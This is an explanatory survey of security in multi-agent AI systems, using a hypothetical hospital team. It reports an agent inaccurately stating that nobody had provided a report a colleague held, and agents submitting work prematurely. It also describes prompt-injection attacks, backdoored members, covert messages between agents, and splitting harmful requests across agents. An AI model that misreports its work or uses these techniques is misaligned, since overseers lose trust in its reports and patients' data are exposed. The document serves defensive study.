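# Secure Collaboration Among Specialised AI Agents, Their Users and External Agents

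## Agents, their users and the parties that can attack them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, memory and messages. Organisations have begun to assign several agents, each with its own expertise and data, to one job. These agents work with the people who need the result and sometimes with agents that other organisations run. They have to share information, but any exchange can leak a secret or introduce a false instruction. Multi-agent security is the study of threats that arise from, or grow through, agents' interactions with one another, with people and with institutions. It covers an instruction that travels from a web page through one agent into another, but not a weak password on one agent's server.

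### Members, owners and models

There is no generally accepted definition of "agent", as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges. The Forum, an association of large AI developers, uses the working definition of a system that carries out goal-directed tasks for a user with external tools. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, has a broader definition. It defines an "AI agent system" as at least one generative model plus software that gives it tools and some discretion, and the system may contain many sub-agents. Because that term can mean one agent or a whole team, it helps to distinguish the two when discussing security. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that act on one another through messages or a shared environment.

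The environment that agents share matters as much as the messages they exchange. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design in which a coordinating agent routes subtasks to specialised agents that share a short-term memory. Two of these agents may influence each other without exchanging messages, because one reads what the other wrote to that memory.

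The coordinating agent, called the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) formalises such a system as $M = (A, H, T)$, where $A$ is the set of agents, $H$ is a tree that records which agent may call which, and $T$ is the set of tools, each available to particular agents. The person talks only to the agent at the root. Every other agent has exactly one caller and treats that caller as its user.

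An agent's user is whoever instructs it, and can be another agent. The user is then different from the agent's principal, which is the person or organisation the agent acts for. For example, an agent inside a company's system takes instructions from an orchestrator, but its principal is the company. If the orchestrator passes along a paragraph that a stranger wrote, the agent receives that text with the same authority as a user's request.

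An external agent is one that a party other than the team's operator runs. It has its own principal and its own instructions, which the team's operator did not write and normally cannot read. (How the team establishes whose agent it is dealing with is a problem in its own right.)

Some teams of agents consist of copies of one model with different instructions, while others combine different models. Copies share the model's weaknesses, so a text that misleads one has a good chance of misleading the others, whatever their jobs. Mixing models seems to remove only part of that danger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that agents read. Some attempts succeeded against each of the 13 models. The attack success rate,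 the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked for 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours and across several model families, though participants could reuse attacks that had worked on another model, which may inflate that result. However, 95 attacks that succeeded against the open-weight model Qwen worked on none of the closed models. The models tested were from 2025, and most had extended reasoning switched off, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the partial overlap of weaknesses seems more likely to last.

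Agents with different owners can run on the same model. If a hospital and an insurer rent the same model from the same developer, their agents will share weaknesses while serving opposed interests. When one party owns all the agents in a system, it can set every agent's permissions, read all the logs and shut the system down. Even then, several parties share the work of securing the system. The Frontier Model Forum lists the model's developer, the deployer, the suppliers of tools, the third parties whose services the agents contact, and the users, who decide how much access to grant.

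### What there is to protect

Security engineers usually distinguish three properties. Confidentiality means that information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means that untrusted parties cannot alter data or steer actions. Availability means that legitimate users can use the system and its data when they need them. These properties can conflict. For example, an agent that restricts access to a patient's allergy list too strictly may withhold it from the ward that needs it. Failures can also happen without an attack. NIST separately lists the risk that a model nobody has tampered with pursues the wrong objective.

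The most common attack in this literature is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text as material for its task and wrongly treats it as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an email agent to summarise the morning's emails, and a message from a stranger contains a hidden line telling the agent to collect and forward the sensitive messages in the inbox. The agent mistakes the line for part of its instructions and forwards the messages.

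The attack first breaks integrity, when a stranger steers the agent, and then confidentiality. The Frontier Model Forum, which gives this example, points out that the agent must be able to read untrusted text, reach private data and send messages outside, all at once. Some practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three abilities stops the theft. In a team, three different agents can each hold one of them, which is one reason a team can be insecure even when each member is secure on its own.

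### A hospital, an insurer and a laboratory

In a hypothetical hospital, a clinician asks an orchestrator to prepare a treatment plan for a cancer patient. The choice of drug depends on a genetic test. The orchestrator has four specialist agents, each for one kind of subtask. It asks the records agent for the patient's history and the literature agent for recent evidence on the candidate drugs. It also works with two external agents, one from a commercial genetics laboratory that supplies the test result and one from the patient's insurer that decides whether the insurer will pay. The scheduling agent then looks for treatment slots, the drafting agent writes the plan, and the clinician reads it and approves or rejects it.

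| Party | Acts for | Data within its reach | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Patient and hospital | Records of her own patients | Starts the task, approves the plan |
| Orchestrator | Hospital | The request and everything the other agents return | Assigns subtasks, writes to the two external agents |
| Records agent | Hospital | All patient files | Returns extracts to the orchestrator |
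| Literature agent | Hospital | Journals and the open web | Searches and summarises |
| Scheduling agent | Hospital | Calendars, contact details | Books and cancels appointments |
| Drafting agent | Hospital | What the orchestrator sends it | Writes the draft plan |
| Insurer's agent | Insurer | Policy terms, past claims | Grants or refuses payment |
| Laboratory's agent | Laboratory | The patient's sample and genetic data | Releases results, offers further tests |

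In the notation above, $A$ has five members and $H$ has four edges, all from the orchestrator. The insurer's and the laboratory's agents belong to neither set. The patient has no agent, although nearly all the data concern him.

The table also shows that risk is spread unevenly across the hospital's agents. The literature agent reads text that anyone on the internet can write, but it has no patient data to leak. The records agent holds the most sensitive data but has no outside connection. The orchestrator receives output from both and writes to two other organisations, so its failure would do the most harm.

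### Five positions for an attacker

Anything that influences this team does so through the clinician's request, the material the members read, the members' own internal workings, or a message from an external agent. An attacker must control or tamper with at least one of these. An external agent can also do harm with no attacker behind it, so there are five positions from which harm can come.

1. A malicious user instructs the orchestrator directly. In the hospital this could be an employee with a valid login who requests a plan for a neighbour in order to read the neighbour's file, or who types in text meant to override the orchestrator's restrictions. A filter that searches documents for foreign instructions is no use against the employee, because the request comes in by the proper door. The protection has to lie in what this particular user may ask for.

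2. With poisoned content, the attacker controls some text that a member will read and nothing else: a web page that the literature agent finds, say, or a letter attached to a referral. Participants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe held this position under generous terms. They saw the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action they had to trigger, so the measured rates are an upper bound for single-turn attacks and no estimate of how often such attacks happen in practice. They also had to keep the agent's final reply free of any sign of the attack. In one scenario an agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. The hospital's equivalent would be a literature summary that omits a dangerous drug interaction, and a clinician who sees only the finished plan would have little reason to suspect it.

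3. A compromised member is one of the hospital's own agents that now works for the attacker, with all the access in its row of the table. It may have carried a backdoor since training, or it may rely on a tool that someone has tampered with. False entries that an attacker has fed into its memory over weeks can have the same effect. Poisoned content can also turn a sound member into a compromised one in the middle of a task. The positions differ in where the attacker starts, and a compromised member starts with the trust of its colleagues.

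4. A malicious external agent takes part in the conversation. Perhaps the laboratory is a fraud, or perhaps an outsider has hijacked an honest laboratory's agent; from the hospital's side the two cases look alike. A web page is a fixed text, whereas this agent can rephrase a request after a refusal or spread it over ten harmless-looking questions. The competition allowed attacker and agent a single turn, so its results do not cover this case. The laboratory's agent can also lie within its proper task. A false genetic result contains no instruction for any filter to find, and it can still lead to the wrong drug.

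5. An honest counterpart asks for more data than it should have. The insurer's agent might request the whole file, psychiatric notes included, because complete files make claims easier to decide. Nobody has hijacked it and it tells no lies. Calling it an attacker stretches the word, but if the orchestrator complies, the patient's notes end up where they do not belong. The defence here is a judgement about which disclosures are proper, and a detector of attacks contributes nothing to it.

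A threat model states who may attack a system, what access they have, and what must remain true despite an attack. Calling a system "secure" means little without one, since a design that withstands poisoned web pages may fail against a rogue employee. When an attacker may control several parties at once, designers usually assume the worst case, in which all those parties cooperate.

### Where the field comes from

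Many of the methods for securing this collaboration are older than AI agents. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have worked on systems whose parts do not fully trust each other. They formulated the principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires, and developed ways to trace how information flows inside a program. In the 1980s they added methods for a group of machines to reach agreement even when some send false messages. Secure multi-party computation, from the same decade, would let several hospitals calculate their patients' average recovery time without showing each other any patient records.

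A community formed under the name multi-agent security in 2023. In August of that year Mehta (2023), in *Multi-Agent Security Workshop*, invited papers for the first workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in New Orleans that December. Mehta wrote that people in cyber security, AI capabilities, safety and policy had few places to exchange what they knew. The programme, NeurIPS's *Multi-Agent Security*, lists Christian Schroeder de Witt, Klaudia Krawiecka and four others as organisers. In a keynote there, Hammond (2023), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argued that systems of many advanced agents carry different kinds of risk from a single agent, and that too little work was being done on those risks.

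A research agenda followed in 2025. Its later revision groups threats by what interaction between agents makes possible, from leaks of private data to failures that cascade through a network, whereas most other surveys organise them by the parts of a single agent. The revision deliberately includes threats that attackers have not yet used widely, so its list is partly a forecast. By January 2026, the US standards agency NIST had asked the public which threats are specific to multi-agent systems, as part of a wider request for information on agent security. Respondents to that request largely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting, according to Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*.

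Much of what needs adapting stems from agents' use of language. A conventional booking program accepts a patient number, a clinic code and a date. A sender can enter false values but, barring bugs, cannot add a new command, because the program has no means of carrying one out. The hospital's orchestrator might instead write to the scheduling agent in ordinary language, "Find him a slot before the second round of chemotherapy, but not on a dialysis day." Agents are used because they can handle such requests without a designer having to foresee them.

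Free wording makes the agents' messages less secure. Facts and instructions arrive in the same sentences, and a model has to judge which is which. The sentence also reveals to the scheduling agent that the patient has cancer and failing kidneys, although nobody copied a line from his file. A filter that looks for diagnosis codes would let it through. Two agents could even use free wording to hide a message inside an innocent one. A hospital can keep fixed forms wherever they suffice, for instance for a claim that consists of a drug code and a dose. Each form limits what an attacker can send and, equally, what the agents can ask of each other.

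## How agents with different expertise divide a task

The hospital could give the whole job to one agent that can open patient files, search journals and book appointments. The hospital would then have no messages between its own agents to secure. The extra complexity of a team of five needs a justification, and the usual one is that each agent is an expert in its part of the job.

### What makes an agent an expert

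Agents can differ in their model, instructions, tools, access to private data, or further training on examples from their field. Some of these differences matter more than others. A simple test is whether another agent running on the same model would have answered the same question differently. A hospital's records agent passes because no other agent can open the patient's file, and the scheduling agent passes because it has access to the calendar. An agent whose only distinction is the instruction "You are an experienced oncologist" fails because that sentence adds no knowledge of oncology to the model.

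Instructions can give an agent knowledge that the others lack, for example if the hospital pastes its own dosing protocol into the drafting agent's instructions. The protocol is still private data, though, and the hospital could give it to any agent. A role description alone adds no information, but it settles which agent does what, and an instruction to look for faults may draw out criticism that a general request would not.

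Different models seem to know different things. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* that most agent teams studied in research are copies of one model with different role descriptions, so they built teams of four different models. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, the best single model answered 29% correctly, but at least one of the four had the right answer for 47.5%. On the easier MMLU Pro, the two figures were 86.5% and 91.8%. The difference between the figures is the most a team could gain by always listening to the right member, though some of it is luck, because four attempts are more likely than one to include a right answer.

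Further training changes the model itself and can add knowledge that would not fit in an instruction. It may well produce the most genuine specialists, but the experiments below do not include it.

### The delegation loop

In early multi-agent systems, an agent announced a task, other agents bid for it, and the announcer awarded it to one of them. According to *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), teams of language models mostly replaced the bidding with fixed roles such as planner, executor and reviewer.

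Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, write the orchestrator's work down as a loop. An orchestrator $\hat{a}$ receives the user's task $t$. The specialists form groups $A_1, \dots, A_n$, and all agents in a group have the same role. In round $i$:

1. The orchestrator derives a subtask $t_i$ from $t$ and from the subtasks already finished, and picks the group $B_i$ whose role fits.
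2. Each agent $k$ in $B_i$ works on $t_i$ independently and returns a response $r_i^k$. The set of these responses is $R_i$.
3. The orchestrator applies an aggregation rule $\mathcal{A}$ and obtains one solution, $y_i = \mathcal{A}(R_i)$.

It then decides whether $t$ needs another subtask. If so, it starts round $i+1$. If not, it combines all $h$ subtasks and their solutions into the final answer, $y = \hat{a}(t, \{(t_1, y_1), \dots, (t_h, y_h)\})$.

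In the hospital, $t_1$ might be "extract anything in the patient's history that is relevant to the choice of drug". Only one agent can do this, so $y_1$ is that agent's answer, which mentions failing kidneys. The orchestrator can use this answer to ask a better second question, such as which candidate drugs are safe for a patient with failing kidneys. Suppose the hospital runs three literature agents, each on a different model. Two recommend the same drug and the third reports a warning about it. A majority vote would drop the warning, but having a model summarise all three responses might keep it.

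The loop combines answers at two points. The rule $\mathcal{A}$ merges several answers to one question, while the final synthesis joins answers to different questions. Voting doesn't apply in the synthesis because the records agent and the scheduling agent were never answering the same question. In a team of real specialists, most of the combining is of this second kind, so the quality of the result depends heavily on what the orchestrator asks. If the orchestrator never asks about the kidneys, the literature agent can correctly answer the wrong question. More generally, Zhu and colleagues write that when a planning agent makes a mistake, the agents after it continue from a false premise.

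As written, the loop handles one subtask at a time. An orchestrator can also send out several at once if none depends on another's result. One agent can search for free treatment slots while another reads the patient's history, but the question about kidney-safe drugs has to wait until the history has been read.

### Who sees what

In Wang and colleagues' loop, each specialist exchanges messages only with the orchestrator, an arrangement called a star. Other communication patterns give the agents different views of the task.

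| Design | Who writes to whom | What a specialist sees | Links for five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Orchestrator and each specialist | Its subtask and whatever the orchestrator attaches | 4 |
| Chain | Each agent to the next | Its predecessor's output | 4 |
| Mesh | Every agent to every other | Everything its colleagues send it, often the whole discussion | 10 |
| Shared memory | Every agent to a common store | Everything in the store, unless access rules hide parts of it | 5, all to the store |

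Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define the star and the mesh in the same way but call them centralised and decentralised. They add two designs, independent and hybrid. In the independent design, agents never communicate, and a program only joins their outputs. The hybrid design is a star with some direct links between specialists.

In a star, only the orchestrator has the full picture, and it passes this on in short messages. A specialist can therefore make a mistake because the orchestrator left out a detail it thought irrelevant. A chain has the same problem at every link, and what one agent leaves out doesn't reach any of the agents after it. A mesh avoids this but needs many more messages, since $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, which is 10 for five agents and 45 for ten. With shared memory, nobody has to work out in advance which agents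 need which fact, so nobody limits which agents can see it.

The hospital's team is a star, and the orchestrator can tell the literature agent about the failing kidneys without telling it whose they are. If the team used a shared memory without access rules, the agent that reads the open web would have the patient's whole history in front of it. (The topology also affects how far an attack can spread.)

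### The Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab is probably the best-known team of AI specialists. Kyle Swanson, James Zou, John Pak and colleagues described it in *Nature* in July 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). Its members had the roles of a human research group. A principal investigator agent set the agenda for discussions and synthesised them, specialists such as an immunologist and a computational biologist contributed ideas, and a scientific critic looked for errors.

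The team's task was to design nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against JN.1 and KP.3, two variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. Both carry mutations that let them escape several existing antibodies. According to Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026) in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the work, the agents decided to modify four known nanobodies rather than invent new ones. A protein language model called ESM rated possible mutations for plausibility. AlphaFold-Multimer then predicted how the promising candidates would fit the viral protein, and Rosetta estimated how strongly they would bind. A weighted score combined the three results and left 92 candidates after a few days of work.

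Human scientists then made and tested the candidates. Bacteria produced more than 90% of them as soluble proteins, so most of the mutations had not ruined the molecule. Two candidates gained the ability to bind to new strains. A mutant of the nanobody Nb21 bound to both JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original Wuhan strain. A mutant of Ty1 bound to JN.1, which unmodified Ty1 did not. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job done quickly* also describes two of the designs as promising in Pak's laboratory.

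That is not yet a treatment. A protein can bind to a virus without stopping it, and Kim, Kwon and colleagues list what still needs testing: whether the nanobodies neutralise the virus, how long they last in the body, whether they provoke an immune reaction and whether they are safe. Stanford's announcement refers to a better way to create a vaccine, which is more than the experiments show.

The humans wrote only about 1% of the project's text, but this figure can understate their contribution. They supervised the work at a high level and ran every laboratory experiment. The commentary also warns that the quality of the agents' output depends heavily on the agenda's wording, so a single sentence that sets the goal can matter more than a hundred pages of discussion.

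Pappu and colleagues count the Virtual Lab among the teams built from copies of one model, so its immunologist probably knew no more immunology than its computational biologist. The real expertise seems to have come from the three protein programs, which compute things a language model can't work out by talking, and from a laboratory test that didn't depend on any agent's opinion. Kim, Kwon and colleagues write that the critic caught errors in code and reasoning, and that groups of generic agents repeated the same arguments and often reached no useful decision. But they give no figures for this, and they report no trial of a single agent with the same three programs. The Virtual Lab is good evidence that a team of agents can do useful design work, but much weaker evidence that the work needed a team.

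### Teams against single agents

A team of agents should be compared with a single agent that has the same tools and computing budget, because otherwise the team may win simply by using more computing power. Kim, Gu and colleagues ran such a comparison in 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one single-agent and four team designs. A later revision extended the study to six sets of tasks. Teams and single agents received the same instructions, tools and allowance of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), which averaged 4,800 per attempt.

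| Benchmark | Task | Success, one agent | Success, star | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analyse companies from filings and news | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Find facts spread over many web pages | 31.8% | 31.9% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair faults in real software | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
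| Terminal-Bench | Run a computer from the command line | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Craft objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

The other team designs showed a similar overall pattern, though the numbers differed. A mesh did slightly better than a single agent on web search (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Independent agents did worst on PlanCraft, scoring 70% below a single agent. Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, teams scored 0.3% below single agents, a negligible difference, but hardly any individual task had a result close to that average.

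The logs show the reason for the two extremes. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the object. In a star arrangement, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages among them used up tokens. In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. None had to wait for the others, and the orchestrator had three sets of findings to combine at the end.

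Under a fixed token budget, communication between agents leaves fewer tokens for each turn. A single agent needed 7.2 turns per attempt on average and a star needed 27.7, so a budget of 4,800 tokens leaves roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 170 for the star. Kim and colleagues estimate that beyond three or four agents, each agent has too few tokens to reason well. That limit probably depends on the budget. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) let total consumption grow with the team and found that, in building web applications, tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents. However, a team that uses few tokens per agent can still build a poor application. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that engineers who link many computers into one system have long faced similar problems, such as fast machines waiting for slow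 ones and copies of the same data becoming inconsistent.

Kim and colleagues also argue that once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of a set of tasks, the drawbacks of adding more agents tend to outweigh the benefits. This rule of thumb held in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark they used to check it. If it's right, teams will have an advantage on fewer tasks as models improve, because single agents will pass that threshold on more of them.

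The statistical evidence for this ceiling is weaker than the paper suggests. In the regression, the ceiling appears as an interaction between a single agent's success and the number of agents, but this interaction was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the data coming from only six benchmarks. The single agent's success by itself stayed significant, but this mostly shows that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team. On Workbench, a mesh also improved on single agents that already succeeded 63% of the time. The paper's claim that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times needs care too, because that figure is an estimate of extra work based on the logs. The paper puts the increase in failed tasks at 1.1 to 1.3 times.

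A larger gap is that the main experiment measures how near-identical agents divide a job, since its agents had the same tools and differed in little more than their roles. Kim and colleagues also tried 13 teams that mixed strong and weak models on the web-search tasks. Mixed stars did 12.6 percentage points worse than stars using only the strong model, while mixed meshes did 2 points better. The agents in these teams differed in strength rather than specialism, and Kim and colleagues leave teams with specialised training to future work.

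### Whether teams listen to their best member

A team whose members have different knowledge benefits from it only if the team follows the member with the relevant knowledge. Pappu and colleagues tested this with exercises that psychologists use on human groups. In one, four agents ranked 15 items by their importance for survival after an imagined crash landing on the moon. One agent had received NASA's reasoning about each item. The agents discussed the ranking for four rounds and then voted.

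The team's ranking contained 79% more error than the expert's. Telling the team who the expert was did not help, as the excess was then 82%, which is the same within the margin of error. In older experiments cited in the paper, human groups usually matched their expert once they knew who it was. The results were a little more encouraging in an exercise about choosing a student president, where each agent had private information about one candidate. When the agents knew who had information on whom, the excess error fell from 66% to 17%, although the uncertainty was large.

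The transcripts suggest that teams fall behind their expert because they compromise instead of deferring. In one, the expert explained that a heating unit was of little use because spacesuits regulate temperature. Another agent called the point valid but proposed a compromise that moved the unit up to eighth place. The more often agents proposed a middle way, the further the team fell behind its expert, and larger teams fell further behind than smaller ones. Pappu and colleagues suspect that agents compromise partly because developers train them to be agreeable, but they did not test this. One benefit of averaging is that it also dilutes a saboteur's influence.

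This result is easy to overstate. The exercises used small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. The paper also reports tests of stronger models on academic questions. In its results table, the largest loss, 41.1%, is for teams that did *not* know who the expert was, compared with an ideal observer who picks a correct agent for every question. The paper's summary instead describes losses of up to 41.1% "even when explicitly told who the expert is". Teams that did know beat the best single model on four of five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, they answered 36% of questions correctly, compared with 29% for the best single model.

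Knowing which agent is the expert helps, at least with better models and clear questions, though teams still fail to use some of what their members know. In the hospital, the orchestrator should be designed to send the question about kidney function to the records agent and use its answer, without consulting the scheduling agent.

### How teams fail

Teams of agents fail in many ways besides deferring to the wrong member, and Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) set out to list them in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. Six experts read 150 logs of teams working, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and named the faults they saw. They refined the definitions until three of them, labelling the same logs separately, agreed closely. A language model then applied the labels to 1,642 logs from seven open-source systems. The systems' failure rates on their tasks ranged from 41% to 86.7%.

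The list has 14 kinds of failure in three categories:

- System design covers faults in the way someone set up the team. Agents repeated steps they had already completed (15.7%), did not notice that the task was finished (12.4%) or ignored its requirements (11.8%).
- Misalignment between agents covers breakdowns in their cooperation. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to other systems, lists withheld information, ignored input and a failure to ask for clarification among them.
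- Task verification covers checks that are missing, incomplete or wrong, and, in the same paper's list, teams that stop too early.

A small omission can make a task fail. In one log, an agent responsible for a phone service had the required username format but did not pass it on, and the supervising agent did not ask for it. The supervising agent repeatedly tried to log in, and the task failed.

Some faults have simple organisational fixes. In ChatDev, a system whose agents play the staff of a software company, the product officer could end a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. When Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the last word, success rose by 9.4% with the same underlying model. That supports their view that weak models are only part of the problem. But some faults on the list aren't failures of teamwork, since a lone agent can also repeat steps or overlook that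 it has finished. The study had no single agents for comparison, so the percentages don't show how much harm dividing the work did. Most of the models it used, such as GPT-4o, are also long out of date.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) is a successor study that uses recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It analyses more than 2,500 runs in which each agent worked for its own principal in its own sealed environment, and no agent could finish the job alone. Many lead agents never contacted a colleague, although they had a directory. Whether they did depended mostly on whether the task's wording mentioned that a colleague had the missing document. In an antitrust case, one lead agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report, when a colleague it had not asked had the report. Others submitted their work while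 they were still waiting for replies.

An orchestrator in a hospital could fail in this way by writing "no kidney values available" because nobody had told it that the records agent had them. The sentence would look to a clinician like a finding about the patient. The study chose difficult boundaries and describes types of failure, so it doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice. It does show that better models have not eliminated the problem.

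### The arithmetic of handovers

Suppose five agents each handle one step of a treatment plan, and each step is correct 95% of the time if all earlier steps were correct. The whole plan is then correct with probability $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$. With ten steps, the probability would be about 0.60. If 95% is instead each step's overall success rate, multiplying is valid only if errors are independent, and they may not be. If all five agents make errors on the same unusual patients, up to 95% of plans could be entirely correct, and the rest could be wrong at every step.

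Now add a checker after each step. It detects a share $d$ of the errors, and the agent then repeats the step once. If $p$ is the chance that a step succeeds, it becomes

$$q = p + (1-p)\,d\,p.$$

With $p = 0.95$ and $d = 0.8$, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time, and all five succeed 94% of the time. Checking only at the end, and repeating the whole chain once if the check finds a fault, succeeds 91% of the time. This needs fewer checks, but each fault found means redoing all five steps. The formula assumes that the checker never rejects correct work. If it rejects one correct answer in ten, the success rate for five checked steps falls from 94% to 92%, because some of the repetitions go wrong.

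Real checkers seem to catch far fewer than 80% of errors. Kim and colleagues report that designs in which an orchestrator or other agents cross-checked the work had 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. In the example, that reduction would lower the error rate per step from 5% to about 3.9% and raise the chance that all five steps succeed from 77% to 82%. The cancer patient would still face an 18% chance that at least one step goes wrong.

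A checker that runs on the same model and reads the same draft is likely to miss the errors that model tends to make. It can notice that a plan contradicts itself, but it has to open the patient's file to notice that the kidney values belong to someone else. In all their runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents with the same fault, in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had supplied any real evidence. In another of its cases, criticism among agents suppressed a minority view that was correct. These are individual cases, but they suggest that designers have to build source checks into the workflow rather than rely on agents to initiate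 them.

### When to use separate agents

Expertise justifies a separate agent when the knowledge lies in a differently trained model, or in data or tools that the other agents should not have. A new role name alone does not justify one. Tools alone are a weaker reason than they seem, since one agent can often use them all. Kim and colleagues found that teams tended to help less on tasks with more tools, but six benchmarks are too few to establish more than a tendency.

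Parallel work is a good reason to divide a task among agents if the subtasks don't depend on one another and a single agent struggles with the whole. The financial tasks met both conditions. Most of the hospital's work doesn't meet the first, because the choice of drug depends on the history and the genetic test, and the plan depends on the choice of drug. Searching for evidence on several drugs at once is an exception.

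The need to keep data apart can justify dividing a task among agents even when the team is slower and no more accurate than one agent. Separate agents keep text from the open web away from the patient's file only if their permissions enforce the separation and the orchestrator doesn't pass everything between them. When a task involves several organisations, separate agents are usually unavoidable. The insurer will not let the hospital's agent search its past claims, so the insurer needs its own agent.

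By these standards, the records agent and the literature agent should be separate. There is also a decent case for keeping the scheduling agent separate, because it can cancel appointments and no other agent needs that power. A separate drafting agent is hard to justify. It has no data or tools of its own, it starts when the others have finished, and the orchestrator could write the plan itself and avoid a handover. The drafting agent would probably be more useful to the hospital as a checker with permission to read this one patient's file.

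## Why agents that are safe alone can be unsafe together

If each of the hospital's five agents refuses harmful requests when the hospital tests it alone, a separate test of the team may seem unnecessary. The argument for skipping it is short:

1. Every agent in the team refuses harmful requests.
2. The team can act only through its agents.
3. So the team refuses harmful requests.

Suppose an employee asks the orchestrator to find out whether his neighbour takes medication for an addiction, and to draft a letter telling the neighbour's employer. The orchestrator asks the records agent for the neighbour's current medication, the literature agent what those drugs usually treat, and the drafting agent for a formal letter about an employee's fitness for work. Each of these agents would probably refuse the full request, but all three tasks are routine in a hospital, so none has an obvious reason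 to refuse its part.

The first premise covers only requests that an agent receives, and none of these three agents received the employee's request. The argument also needs the premise that a request which is harmful as a whole will look harmful to at least one agent whose help the team needs. This premise can fail because dividing the work can hide the request's purpose from every agent that does the work, so none of them can object to it.

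In a star, the orchestrator still reads the whole request, and nothing happens if it refuses. So the argument would still hold there if every model that refuses to do a harmful task also refused to delegate it in pieces. Whether models do this is an empirical question.

### Proofs that safety does not compose

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) calls a property compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it. The paper defines a system as safe if no agent in it ever requests a program from a set of dangerous ones. It proves that safety is not compositional by constructing agents $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$ that are each safe alone on every input but are unsafe together exactly when $i = j$. For example, $\alpha_3$ is safe with $\beta_5$, but $\alpha_3$ and $\beta_3$ together will request a dangerous program.

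A smaller example comes from *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), which needs only three capabilities and one rule:

$$a \wedge b \Rightarrow c$$

Suppose one agent has $a$, another has $b$, and $c$ is forbidden. Neither agent can reach $c$ alone, but together they can, because the rule that gives $c$ requires both $a$ and $b$. In the hospital, $a$ might be a list of numbers for patients with a sensitive diagnosis, and $b$ the ability to look up a patient's name from their number. This could not happen if every rule had only one condition. Anything the pair could reach would then trace back through single steps to one starting capability, and the agent with that capability could have taken the same steps alone.

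One counterexample can refute a general rule, but it doesn't show how often real teams fail. *Safety is Non-Compositional* concludes that better component design cannot repair the problem, which seems too strong as practical advice. The theorem is about capabilities that someone has combined, but a hospital can refuse to combine them, for instance by not letting the scheduling agent look up names for a list of diagnoses.

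In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend testing whether interaction contributes to a failure by removing the link between the agents and seeing what changes. If the failure stays the same, it came from the individual agents. If it becomes rarer, interaction had amplified it, and if it disappears, the combination had created it. Collusion needs a different test because a single agent cannot collude. They also point out that interaction sometimes makes a system safer.

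### The experiment with 13 designs

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave teams of agents the harmful tasks from three existing collections designed for single agents. BrowserART has 100 web browser tasks, such as deception and fraud, RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious programs, and OS-Harm supplied 44 tasks on a desktop computer. The attacker was always a malicious user who typed the request openly. Each environment also had 42 or 50 ordinary tasks, to check whether designs that refused more were simply less useful.

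The first of the 13 designs is a single agent with all the tools. Six are stars with different roles, three with an orchestrator and one executor, and three with an orchestrator and two, three or four specialists. Two more connect four specialists in a chain or a mesh. The last four are a star and a mesh in two versions each, one where agents can also see their own earlier reasoning and one where they can also see everything all agents have done. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were tested on all 13 designs in all three environments. GPT-5-mini was tested in the browser and on the desktop, and Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-VL and Llama 70B only in the browser.

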